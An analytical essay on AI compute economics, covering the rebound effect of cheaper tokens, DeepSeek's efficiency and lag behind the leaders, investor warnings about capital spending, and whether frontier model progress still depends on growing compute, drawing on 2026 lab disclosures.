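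V4.1-Flash shows a faster fall in the compute needed. DeepSeek rates its base model as comparable to V4-Pro's, though V4.1-Flash came out less than five months later and used less than half the estimated pretraining compute. At that pace, the compute needed would fall about eightfold a year, close to the estimates from larger samples. However, this is a single pair of models, and DeepSeek did the testing. DeepSeek also reports that V4.1-Flash is still behind much larger models on scientific tasks that require expert knowledge. Its smaller size may be the reason, since V4-Pro does far better on factual questions than the smaller V4-Flash.

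Catching up has been harder. DeepSeek came closest to the leaders with R1 in January 2025, while RL was still cheap. By August 2026, V4-Flash was at least nine points behind the leading American models on the Artificial Analysis index, and seven behind Moonshot's Kimi K3. V4-Pro would presumably have done better, but DeepSeek had not yet officially released it.

Liang's figures make it possible to check how much of the lag compute can explain. If a follower uses the same methods as the leader but has only a twentieth of the compute, and the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, the follower's lag should be

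ln 20 / ln 6 ≈ 1.7 years

or about 20 months. At a tenfold yearly fall, it would be 16 months. Liang's longer estimates, of 12 to 24 months, are close to this, and they suggest that DeepSeek was about as far behind as its shortage of chips would predict. If the true lag was only 3 to 6 months, DeepSeek must have had some further advantage. It could have had better methods than the leaders or learned from their models' output, or its models may be better at benchmarks than at other work.

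DeepSeek has not advanced the overall frontier. It described V3 and V4-Pro as the best open models when they were released, but the best closed models were ahead of them on broad measures. Its record cannot show whether a leader could keep improving without new chips, because DeepSeek was never the leader and kept adding chips. It may still help others advance the frontier, because it publishes its methods and a company with more chips can use those methods in larger training runs.

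## Does cheaper AI reduce spending or raise it?

If other companies used DeepSeek's methods to produce the same answers with half the compute, the industry might buy fewer chips, or it might buy more because cheaper answers would attract new uses.

### The rebound effect

In 1865 the British economist William Stanley Jevons argued that using coal more efficiently would lead people to burn more of it, because they would find more uses for cheaper power. Economists call this extra use the rebound effect. When it exceeds the original saving, they call it the Jevons paradox.

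Cheaper AI raises spending only if the quantity bought rises by more than 1% for each 1% fall in price, because spending is price times quantity (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025, *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*). This percentage rise in quantity is the price elasticity of demand.

Suppose customers buy 1 trillion tokens at $2 per million, which costs them $2 million, and the price then halves. With an elasticity of 2, they buy 4 trillion tokens and spend $4 million. With an elasticity of 0.5, they buy 1.41 trillion and spend $1.41 million.

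The effect on chip demand depends on why the price fell. If each token now takes half the compute, the number of chips needed changes in proportion to spending, doubling in the first example and falling by 29% in the second. If the seller has only accepted a smaller profit, each token takes as much compute as before, so any extra use requires more chips, even if customers spend less in total.

### Cars, computers and AI

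Epoch AI argues that better algorithms will raise spending on compute, but it doesn't rely on the Jevons paradox. Most studies of modern energy markets find that greater efficiency raises demand too little to increase total energy use. More efficient cars, for example, have mostly lowered drivers' costs without making them drive much more. But more efficient use of water has often led people to use more of it.

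The elasticity of demand for computers has been both above and below 1. The cost of a calculation fell more than a trillionfold between 1945 and 2006. Spending on computers rose from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of GDP in 2000, then shrank as a share of the economy after the dot-com crash. Epoch AI suggests that the market had saturated, as it did for mobile phones, since most people have little use for a second one. The elasticity for AI could also be above 1 for years and then fall below it.

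Epoch AI expects AI to avoid this for longer because it can replace labour. Wages make up about 60% of US GDP and computing hardware about 0.6%, so spending on compute could grow 100-fold if AI could do all human work. This estimate of how large the market could become is weak evidence about whether a price cut next year would raise spending.

The effect on spending also depends on the kind of efficiency. Epoch AI expects DeepSeek-V3's design improvements to make larger training runs more attractive, while distillation mostly lets more companies reach an existing level of capability.

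### After the DeepSeek crash

Investors at first bet that cheaper AI would reduce demand for chips. Nvidia's shares fell 17% on 27 January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1. *How DeepSeek has changed artificial intelligence and what it means for Europe* (Martens, 2025) puts the loss across the stock market at a trillion dollars. In March 2025, Martens judged that investors had been too quick to conclude that heavy spending on AI infrastructure no longer made sense.

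The big technology companies went on to spend far more. Fitzgerald's figures imply that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta made about $114 billion of capital investments in the third quarter of 2025 and over $210 billion a year later. In July 2026 analysts expected the four to spend $870 billion in 2027, according to Open Magazine's *US AI Boom Risks ‘Massive Capital Destruction’ as China Gains Edge* (2026). By October the forecast had risen to $993 billion, according to 龙's *Jefferies警告“2008时刻* (2026).

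The investors who sold Nvidia because they expected spending to fall were wrong, at least for the next two years. But this doesn't prove that efficiency caused the increase. Spending on AI compute had already grown more than a thousandfold during the years of rapid algorithmic progress before R1. The companies were also competing with each other, and reasoning models and agents, which use far more tokens per task, were becoming useful.

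Spending on AI can rise after a price cut even when the cut itself reduces spending, because better models also increase use. Suppose the price of AI halves in a year when better models alone would have tripled its use. If use quadruples, spending doubles, which could be mistaken for a strong rebound from the price cut. Without the cut, spending would have tripled. The cut raised use by only a third, an elasticity of about 0.4, and so reduced spending.

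Efficiency may also be part of the reason the models improved, as Epoch AI argues. To measure its full effect, researchers would have to know how good the models would have been without it, and they can't learn that from the spending record.

### What customers did when tokens got cheaper

The price of a token can fall because a given level of capability gets cheaper or because customers move to cheaper models. Demirer and colleagues found that the lowest price for a model as good as GPT-4 fell about 1,000-fold in two years. Yet the average price customers paid barely changed in 2025, because they kept moving to better models. Du (2026) similarly finds in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* that prices of the cheapest class of models halved about every 1.1 years, while prices of flagship models showed no steady decline.

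Average prices were flat, so spending grew with use. Businesses' average monthly spending on tokens rose 13-fold between January 2025 and January 2026, according to Ramp's *The tokenmaxxing comedown* (2026). Ramp sells software for managing company spending and can see what its customers pay.

Silicon Data's index of average token prices fell 54% between late May and October 2026, to less than $1 per million tokens, Phillips (2026) reports in *The AI boom has a new complication*. The index fell 29% in August alone. 金融界's *Token跌穿一美元”的图表刷屏全网* (2026) calculates that use had to grow by about 41% that month to keep revenue constant.

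On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to many models, token use rose about 47% in August and spending rose about 7%, according to 赵 in *每百万Token跌破1美元*. If lower prices had caused all the growth in use, the price elasticity of demand would be about 1.2. But use was growing quickly anyway, so the true elasticity was probably lower.

Ramp's customers responded less. Their token spending was flat in August and September even though they used more tokens. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that total AI spending then rose 1.65% in October to a new peak. *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (Ramp, 2026) reports that at the top 1% of companies by AI spending, median spending per employee fell from $7,976 in July to $7,205 in August. Summer holidays may explain some of this drop, but some companies had also made cheaper models the default for their staff.

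Demirer and colleagues tried to separate the effect of price from that of quality by comparing companies that sell access to the same open model. A provider that charged 1% less sold about 1.1% more tokens. Some of those sales came from rival providers and did not add to total demand, so Demirer and colleagues conclude that the elasticity of the whole market is probably below 1 in the short run. They leave the long run open because companies need time to find new uses for AI.

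*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, gives a much lower figure. A model that is 10% cheaper gets 0.5–0.7% more use. This comparison is less reliable, because expensive models are usually better and people choose them for that reason.

These figures suggest that a sudden price cut does not raise customers' spending much, if at all. The large increases of 2025 came while the average price was steady, so better models and new uses probably contributed more than low prices.

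Chip rents give a different picture because they also reflect demand from training and research. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reports that rents rose during 2026 while token prices fell, and concludes that AI companies' costs are increasingly above what they can charge. The two prices alone don't show this, because a chip that produces twice as many tokens an hour earns the same at half the price per token. But rising rents do suggest that efficiency had not created a surplus of chips.

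### Jefferies' warning

Christopher Wood, global head of equity strategy at the investment bank Jefferies (IANS, 2026), was the best-known pessimist in 2026. He expects "massive capital destruction" in the United States as cheap open Chinese models take market share. He argues that as these models approach the quality of the best American ones, American developers will have to cut prices and may not earn enough to pay for the data centres that others are building for them.

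Wood worries mainly that the investment depends on so few customers. In mid-2026 Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle had $2.34 trillion of signed but unfulfilled orders. About half was due from OpenAI and Anthropic, neither of which was profitable. Wood compares the cloud companies' position to unsecured lending and sees a parallel with the 2008 housing crisis.

This is an investment bank's view of what shareholders will earn, and it doesn't require demand for AI to fall, because a cloud company can fill its data centres and still lose money if customers pay too little. In June, Jefferies itself predicted that cheaper models could increase demand for computing hardware, according to Beijing Bulletin's *Jefferies says cheaper AI models to boost infrastructure demand*. Wood has recommended shares in chipmakers over those of cloud companies since 2023, so he also has an investment record to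 defend.

His evidence that Chinese models are winning is mixed. In the last full week of September, the leading Chinese models processed 76 trillion tokens on OpenRouter and the leading American ones processed 14 trillion. But token counts don't measure spending, and Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost about 90% less than closed ones of similar capability. If Chinese models charged a tenth as much per token as American ones, the American models would still have received about 65% of the money spent on the two groups.

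OpenRouter's users are also mostly app developers and start-ups. Among US businesses that pay for AI, Ramp finds that at most 6.4% use open models, and it concludes that these models are not causing the fall in spending. Ramp's customers are mainly moving to cheaper models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Chinese models can still push prices down without winning many of these customers. In *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices*, Liu (2026) credits Chinese competition for OpenAI's summer price cuts and Anthropic's decision to drop a planned price rise for Sonnet 5. The losses Wood predicts could therefore happen even if American companies kept most of the market.

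Other Jefferies analysts say it now takes little money to enter the market. 李 reports in *AI价格战愈演愈烈，入场壁垒也在下降* that Sapiens AI, a Singapore developer that had raised only about $20 million, reached Artificial Analysis' list of the 14 leading models in September. The same analysts think building the very best model still takes a great deal of compute.

### When nobody can buy more chips

The rebound argument works only if a company with more customers can get more chips. Higher interest rates weaken the rebound but don't stop it. If efficiency doubles but more expensive loans add 20% to the cost of running a chip, the cost of a token falls by 40% instead of 50%. Capital rationing is more severe because lenders won't lend more, even to borrowers who would pay a higher rate.

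By autumn 2026 the big cloud companies faced higher borrowing costs, but lenders were not yet limiting how much they could borrow. The five largest had issued $229 billion of bonds that year, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025. Since early June, the extra interest that investors demanded from Amazon, Google and Meta had risen by 0.13 to 0.16 percentage points, or at most $16 million a year on a $10 billion loan. By the end of August, 78 of the 91 bonds issued that year traded below their issue price, although a general rise in interest rates would also lower bond prices.

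Smaller cloud companies that borrowed to build data centres before they had tenants are more exposed. Fortune (2026) reports that Morgan Stanley considers up to $300 billion of their bonds vulnerable if token prices fall.

Suppose lenders do stop, the number of chips stays fixed, and a new method doubles the tokens each chip can produce. The industry can then sell twice as many tokens, regardless of demand. The table assumes that all the chips serve customers and that the price settles where customers buy every token produced. For comparison, the second column shows what would happen if companies could freely buy or give up chips and passed the whole saving on to customers.

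| Price elasticity | Chips in use if capital is available | Token price with fixed chips | Revenue per chip with fixed chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | fall by 29% | falls by 75% | halves |
| 1 | unchanged | halves | unchanged |
| 2 | double | falls by 29% | rises by 41% |

With an elasticity of 2, companies would like to double their number of chips but can't. Customers still get twice as many tokens, and unmet demand keeps the price up, so each chip earns more from serving customers. That makes it harder for a developer to set chips aside for research. With an elasticity of 0.5, customers would pay so little for the extra tokens that a developer might do better to use the spare capacity for training and experiments, if it could still pay its bills.

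Rationing may also affect only some developers. If a developer that can't borrow competes for rented chips with companies that can, the rebound works against it, because efficiency makes chips more valuable to its rivals and they bid up the rent. The developer's own efficiency gains may then go towards paying the higher rent when it renews its contracts.

The rebound argument therefore stops applying to capital spending once higher expected revenue no longer gets a company more chips. It can apply again if the existing chips earn enough to pay for new ones or to persuade lenders to return. This is plausible if the elasticity is 2, because revenue per chip then rises by 41%.

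If the elasticity is below 1, efficiency gains could make lenders withdraw. 赵 describes a note in which a Goldman Sachs trader gives the example of token prices falling 30% while use grows 20%. Revenue then falls by 16%, but interest on the data centres is still due. Suppose a cloud company had $100 million of revenue and $90 million of costs, most of them fixed. Its $10 million profit would become a loss of about $6 million, even though its customers were using more AI.

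## Has frontier progress come loose from capital spending?

A cloud company that loses money on its data centres will eventually buy fewer chips. How much that would slow frontier AI progress depends on whether that progress still requires a growing supply of compute. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published training figures that led some observers to conclude that frontier models need much less compute than they had thought.

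### What would count as decoupling

Frontier progress no longer depends on growth in capital spending if the best models would keep improving at their usual pace after the leading developers' total compute stopped growing. Total compute includes experiments, the production of training data and answers to customers, as well as final training runs, so a fall in the compute used for single runs is not enough to show this. If a laboratory's total compute grows from 10^27 to 4 × 10^27 FLOP a year while its largest run stays at 10^26 FLOP, that run's share falls from 10% to 2.5%, but the laboratory still has to pay for four times as much compute.

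The test also needs a figure for the usual pace. Epoch AI finds that the frontier on its capability index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. The latest scores imply a slightly faster rise of about 16 points a year, from 142.7 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 to 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. The table shows how long it would take to tell that pace from one half as fast.

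| Time since compute stopped growing | Gain at the usual pace | Gain at half the pace |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4 points | 2 points |
| 1 year | 16 points | 8 points |
| 2 years | 32 points | 16 points |

The 90% confidence interval for o1's score runs from 140.9 to 143.7, so a difference of two points after three months would mean little. The first models released after a compute freeze would also build on experiments from before it. A convincing test would have to last at least a year, and preferably two. If only one developer stopped adding compute, that developer would also have to progress without using methods or model outputs from competitors that were still adding it.

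### Smaller training runs

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took considerably less. Some of these models advanced the frontier. According to backslashN, the count includes reinforcement learning, so the totals are not low because Anthropic left out the later stages of training.

Outsiders had expected larger numbers. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of training runs from chip supplies and prices, had guessed that each of the Claude Opus 4 models took as much compute as a cluster of 50,000 H100s could supply. After the disclosure, Nesov halved the guess to 25,000.

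The claim covers only "most" models, so the strongest may have used more compute. Nesov thinks that the Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, used more than 10^26 FLOP, and offers 3 × 10^26 as a possible figure for Fable 5. Nesov also guesses that pretraining methods that became available during 2026 cut the compute needed to about a third. If both guesses are right, a new model as good as Fable 5 would take about 10^26 FLOP, but the next, larger Claude model would take around 1.5 × 10^27, five times as much as Fable 5, so Anthropic's largest run would still grow despite the better methods. That run would cost about $2 billion at 2024 rental prices, given that Nesov counts 16-bit operations, which an H100 performs half as fast as 8-bit ones.

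The disclosure covers only released models, but 机器之心 reports that an unreleased Anthropic model from November scored 186.3 on the company's own capability index, about seven points above Fable 5.2.

A small training run can also depend on a large one. Nesov suspects that Anthropic made one of its Opus models partly by distilling from the much larger Mythos. A count of that Opus model's training compute would normally leave out the compute that went into Mythos, just as DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure left out the cost of the models whose answers it may have used.

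Anthropic had a political reason to publish the figure, but there is little reason to doubt it. The safety laws in California and New York set the threshold for frontier models at 10^26 FLOP, and since June Anthropic has wanted the rules to apply to large developers from 10^25. Evidence that strong models fall below the current threshold supports its case. But publishing the figure also gave competitors useful information, and IT之家 reports that Anthropic expects the lower threshold to affect it more than most other developers because it believes it trains models more efficiently.

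Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used less training compute for its flagship GPT-5, released in August 2025, than for GPT-4.5, released that February, although GPT-5 was clearly the stronger model. This estimate comes from outside OpenAI, but it fits the returns at the time, when a small amount of reinforcement learning improved a model more than a large amount of extra pretraining. For a while, a larger run was not OpenAI's best use of additional money for improving capability.

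GPT-5 and the Claude models of 2026 show that the frontier can advance without ever-larger training runs. Progress may still require growing budgets, because final training runs are a small part of a leading lab's spending on research compute.

### OpenAI's loss figures

In November 2026 Pachocki published the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code. He wrote that the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but that shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify publishing them. The table gives some of the figures, taken from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and 机器之心.

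| Model | Date | Pretraining loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.732 |

Cotra and Denain, writing for METR, found the sevenfold acceleration in this series by fitting two straight lines that meet at a break in February 2026. Loss fell by 0.022 a year before the break and by 0.156 a year after it. They left the unreleased model out of the fit. With so few models, the ratio between the two rates is uncertain, and 机器之心 gives METR's range as roughly 4 to 10. Even so, the change is large. At the old rate, the fall from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra would have taken more than six years instead of 19 months.

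Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 was hardly better at predicting text than GPT-4, which was almost three years older. OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from what it did after pretraining.

The acceleration in February 2026 seems to have happened mainly at OpenAI, since Anthropic's figures show no comparable break. The two companies measure loss on different text, so each one's recent rate has to be compared with its own past. The loss of the best released Claude models fell from 0.313 in March 2023 to 0.250 in April 2026, or about 0.020 a year. It then fell to 0.237 with Fable 5.2 in November, or about 0.022 a year. Counting the unreleased November model, at 0.225, raises the recent rate to 0.043 a year, about double the old one. These are rates between pairs of points rather than fitted lines, but even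 a doubling is well short of OpenAI's sevenfold acceleration.

### Why loss fell faster

Larger training runs could account for part of the fall, but probably not for most of it. GPT-4.5 received roughly ten times as much pretraining as GPT-4, and its loss was about 0.034 lower. If every tenfold increase bought the same reduction, the further fall of 0.115 to GPT-6.2 Astra would have required

10^(0.115 / 0.034) ≈ 2,400

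times as much compute. OpenAI's spending on compute has grown about threefold a year, which comes to about sevenfold in the 21 months between the two models. The estimate is rough, since GPT-4.5 may have been an unusually inefficient run. If a tenfold increase normally buys twice as large a reduction, the required factor drops to about 50. OpenAI could have managed that only by giving the final run a much larger share of its chips as well.

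This leaves a large role for better methods and data, and Pachocki seems to agree. According to overfeed.news, he thinks there could be "a similar avalanche of fundamental pretraining advancements" as soon as 2027. But the methods may work best in large runs, in which case OpenAI needed both the methods and the scale.

The LessWrong commenter gw (2026) offers a less dramatic account in *gw's Shortform* and thinks Cotra and Denain should have included it. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. When it solved the problem, around March 2026, it could apply two years of accumulated research in one model. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model in similar terms. The company could then enlarge its runs in several quick steps, because by then it had far more chips than its pretraining was using. The five or six months between that model and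 GPT-6.2 Astra would have been enough, since outsiders usually estimate that the largest runs take three or four months.

This account fits Anthropic's steadier curve, because Anthropic had no such backlog. If it is right, OpenAI was drawing on research it had already done and chips that it or its cloud providers had already paid for. A developer with a similar backlog could keep improving after its money ran out, but only until it had used up that backlog.

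Some of the fall may come from the way OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord suspects an artefact and that OpenAI admits the sample of code is small, but Mowshowitz himself thinks an artefact is unlikely. OpenAI also may not have corrected for a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in how it splits text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the change could hide some progress before 2025, but it can't explain a break in 2026. A larger share of code in the training data could explain the break, because it would help a model predict OpenAI's code without improving it as much at other things.

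Capability has not accelerated nearly as much as the fall in pretraining loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports an explanation that METR proposed on 5 December. Models differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens before they answer, which affects benchmark scores but not pretraining loss. A new base model might predict text much better than the last one but gain less from extra reasoning, so its benchmark scores would rise only as fast as usual. METR calls this a hypothesis and reviewed the note less thoroughly than its ordinary reports. If the hypothesis is right, the drop in loss is a poor measure of how fast the frontier moved in 2026.

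### The data that would settle it

OpenAI could separate the effects of larger runs and better methods by training two models it had no commercial reason to build, or by estimating their losses. One would use the new methods with the old amount of compute, which is the test Davidson proposes, and the other would use the old methods with the new amount. The losses in this table are invented.

| | Old amount of compute | New amount of compute |
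|---|---|---|
| Old methods | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| New methods | 0.85 | 0.76 |

In this example, more compute alone lowers loss by 0.04 and better methods alone lower it by 0.05. Together they lower it by 0.14, so the remaining 0.05 comes from combining them. A developer that adopted the better methods but kept its runs at the old size would have lowered loss by only 0.05, a little over a third of the total progress.

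The model with new methods and old compute would be cheap for a leading laboratory to train. The one with old methods at full scale would cost as much as a frontier run, so OpenAI would probably estimate that model's loss from a series of smaller models. OpenAI would also need to test all the models on several kinds of text, to rule out an improvement specific to OpenAI's own code.

Even a complete table would leave out the cost of finding the new methods. To learn whether the frontier could move on a fixed budget, outsiders would also need to know how much compute each laboratory used for research each year. Anthropic has made a start by publishing how it divided its compute in a single week, but outsiders would need regular figures that include totals to see whether its total compute is growing.

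### Evidence that compute still matters

Google DeepMind gave the most direct testimony that compute matters. In October 2026, the month of its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), it credited the model's above-trend score to more compute and organisational investment. The improvement was large, with Artificial Analysis scoring Argon 23 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Google's previous model of that class, released more than seven months earlier.

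Argon is a better example of catching up than of moving the frontier, since it only matched OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the firm's index. It also generated about 62,000 tokens per task, compared with Astra's 27,000, so part of its score may have come from longer reasoning. Longer reasoning still takes compute, but customers pay for it with every answer. A task costs $3.98 with Argon at Google's standard prices and $3.26 with Astra. Google also did not publish figures that would separate the effect of compute from that of organisational investment.

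Koray Kavukcuoglu later emphasized AI's help in an interview covered in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). This doesn't contradict the earlier explanation, because the AI systems that help design, train and debug their successors run on Google's chips.

Even Kaplan, whose company made the case for small training runs, calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. According to 机器之心, he says this because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning still need enormous amounts of it.

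The spending record supports him. Anthropic's compute cost about $1.7 billion in an average quarter of 2025 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost six times as much. Some of the increase came from higher chip rents and growing customer use, so its research compute may have grown more slowly. But a company that could stay at the frontier with constant compute would have had little reason to increase research spending, unless it expected the extra compute to speed up progress.

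In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, nostalgebraist observes that the two leading companies each doubled their rate of improvement once, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025. Anthropic has since improved faster than OpenAI, and its spending on compute has also grown faster, about fourfold a year compared with threefold. One would expect this if progress depended on growth in compute, but two companies are too few to establish it, and Anthropic had been improving slightly faster even before its rate doubled. nostalgebraist suspects that both accelerations came from the adoption of large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. If so, a new method set off each acceleration, and the companies had the chips to use it.

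### Why no leader has run the test

No leading laboratory has kept its total compute constant for even a year. A developer that did so voluntarily would risk its lead and its customers to answer a question that interests its competitors just as much. Better methods make a voluntary freeze less likely because they raise the return on additional chips. Developers have also signed contracts that will add capacity for years. As long as investors and customers keep paying, the leaders will improve their methods and add compute at the same time.

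Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that AI labour has already made research at Anthropic about twice as fast without running into a shortage of compute, which rules out the strictest claims about bottlenecks. He thinks a shortage could still appear later, and that progress might be much slower if training runs could not grow. But Anthropic was adding chips throughout this period, so its acceleration doesn't show how much AI labour would help if compute stayed fixed.

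The closest natural experiment is OpenAI's stall in pretraining. Its base models hardly improved from GPT-4 in early 2023 to GPT-5.2 in late 2025, and GPT-5 even used less training compute than its predecessor. Yet frontier progress sped up over that period, and OpenAI had the leading models for part of it. Ivanov found a weaker version of this pattern among open-weight models, which improved about half as fast at constant loss as they did overall.

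OpenAI's total compute kept growing, though, while the quality of its base models stood still. The company increased the compute for reinforcement learning by several orders of magnitude from a tiny base, because this was a better use of additional chips than a larger pretraining run. When scaling reinforcement learning also became expensive, OpenAI went back to improving its base models, and by late 2026 their loss was falling faster than ever. The stall is good evidence that progress can continue when a lab puts additional compute to a different use, but much weaker evidence that it can continue without additional compute.

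A smaller experiment began on 30 November 2026, when Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. The delay limits one use of compute but not the total, because the company's chips will keep running. It is also very short, since the frontier usually gains about two points on Epoch AI's index in six weeks, which is less than the uncertainty in a typical model's score.
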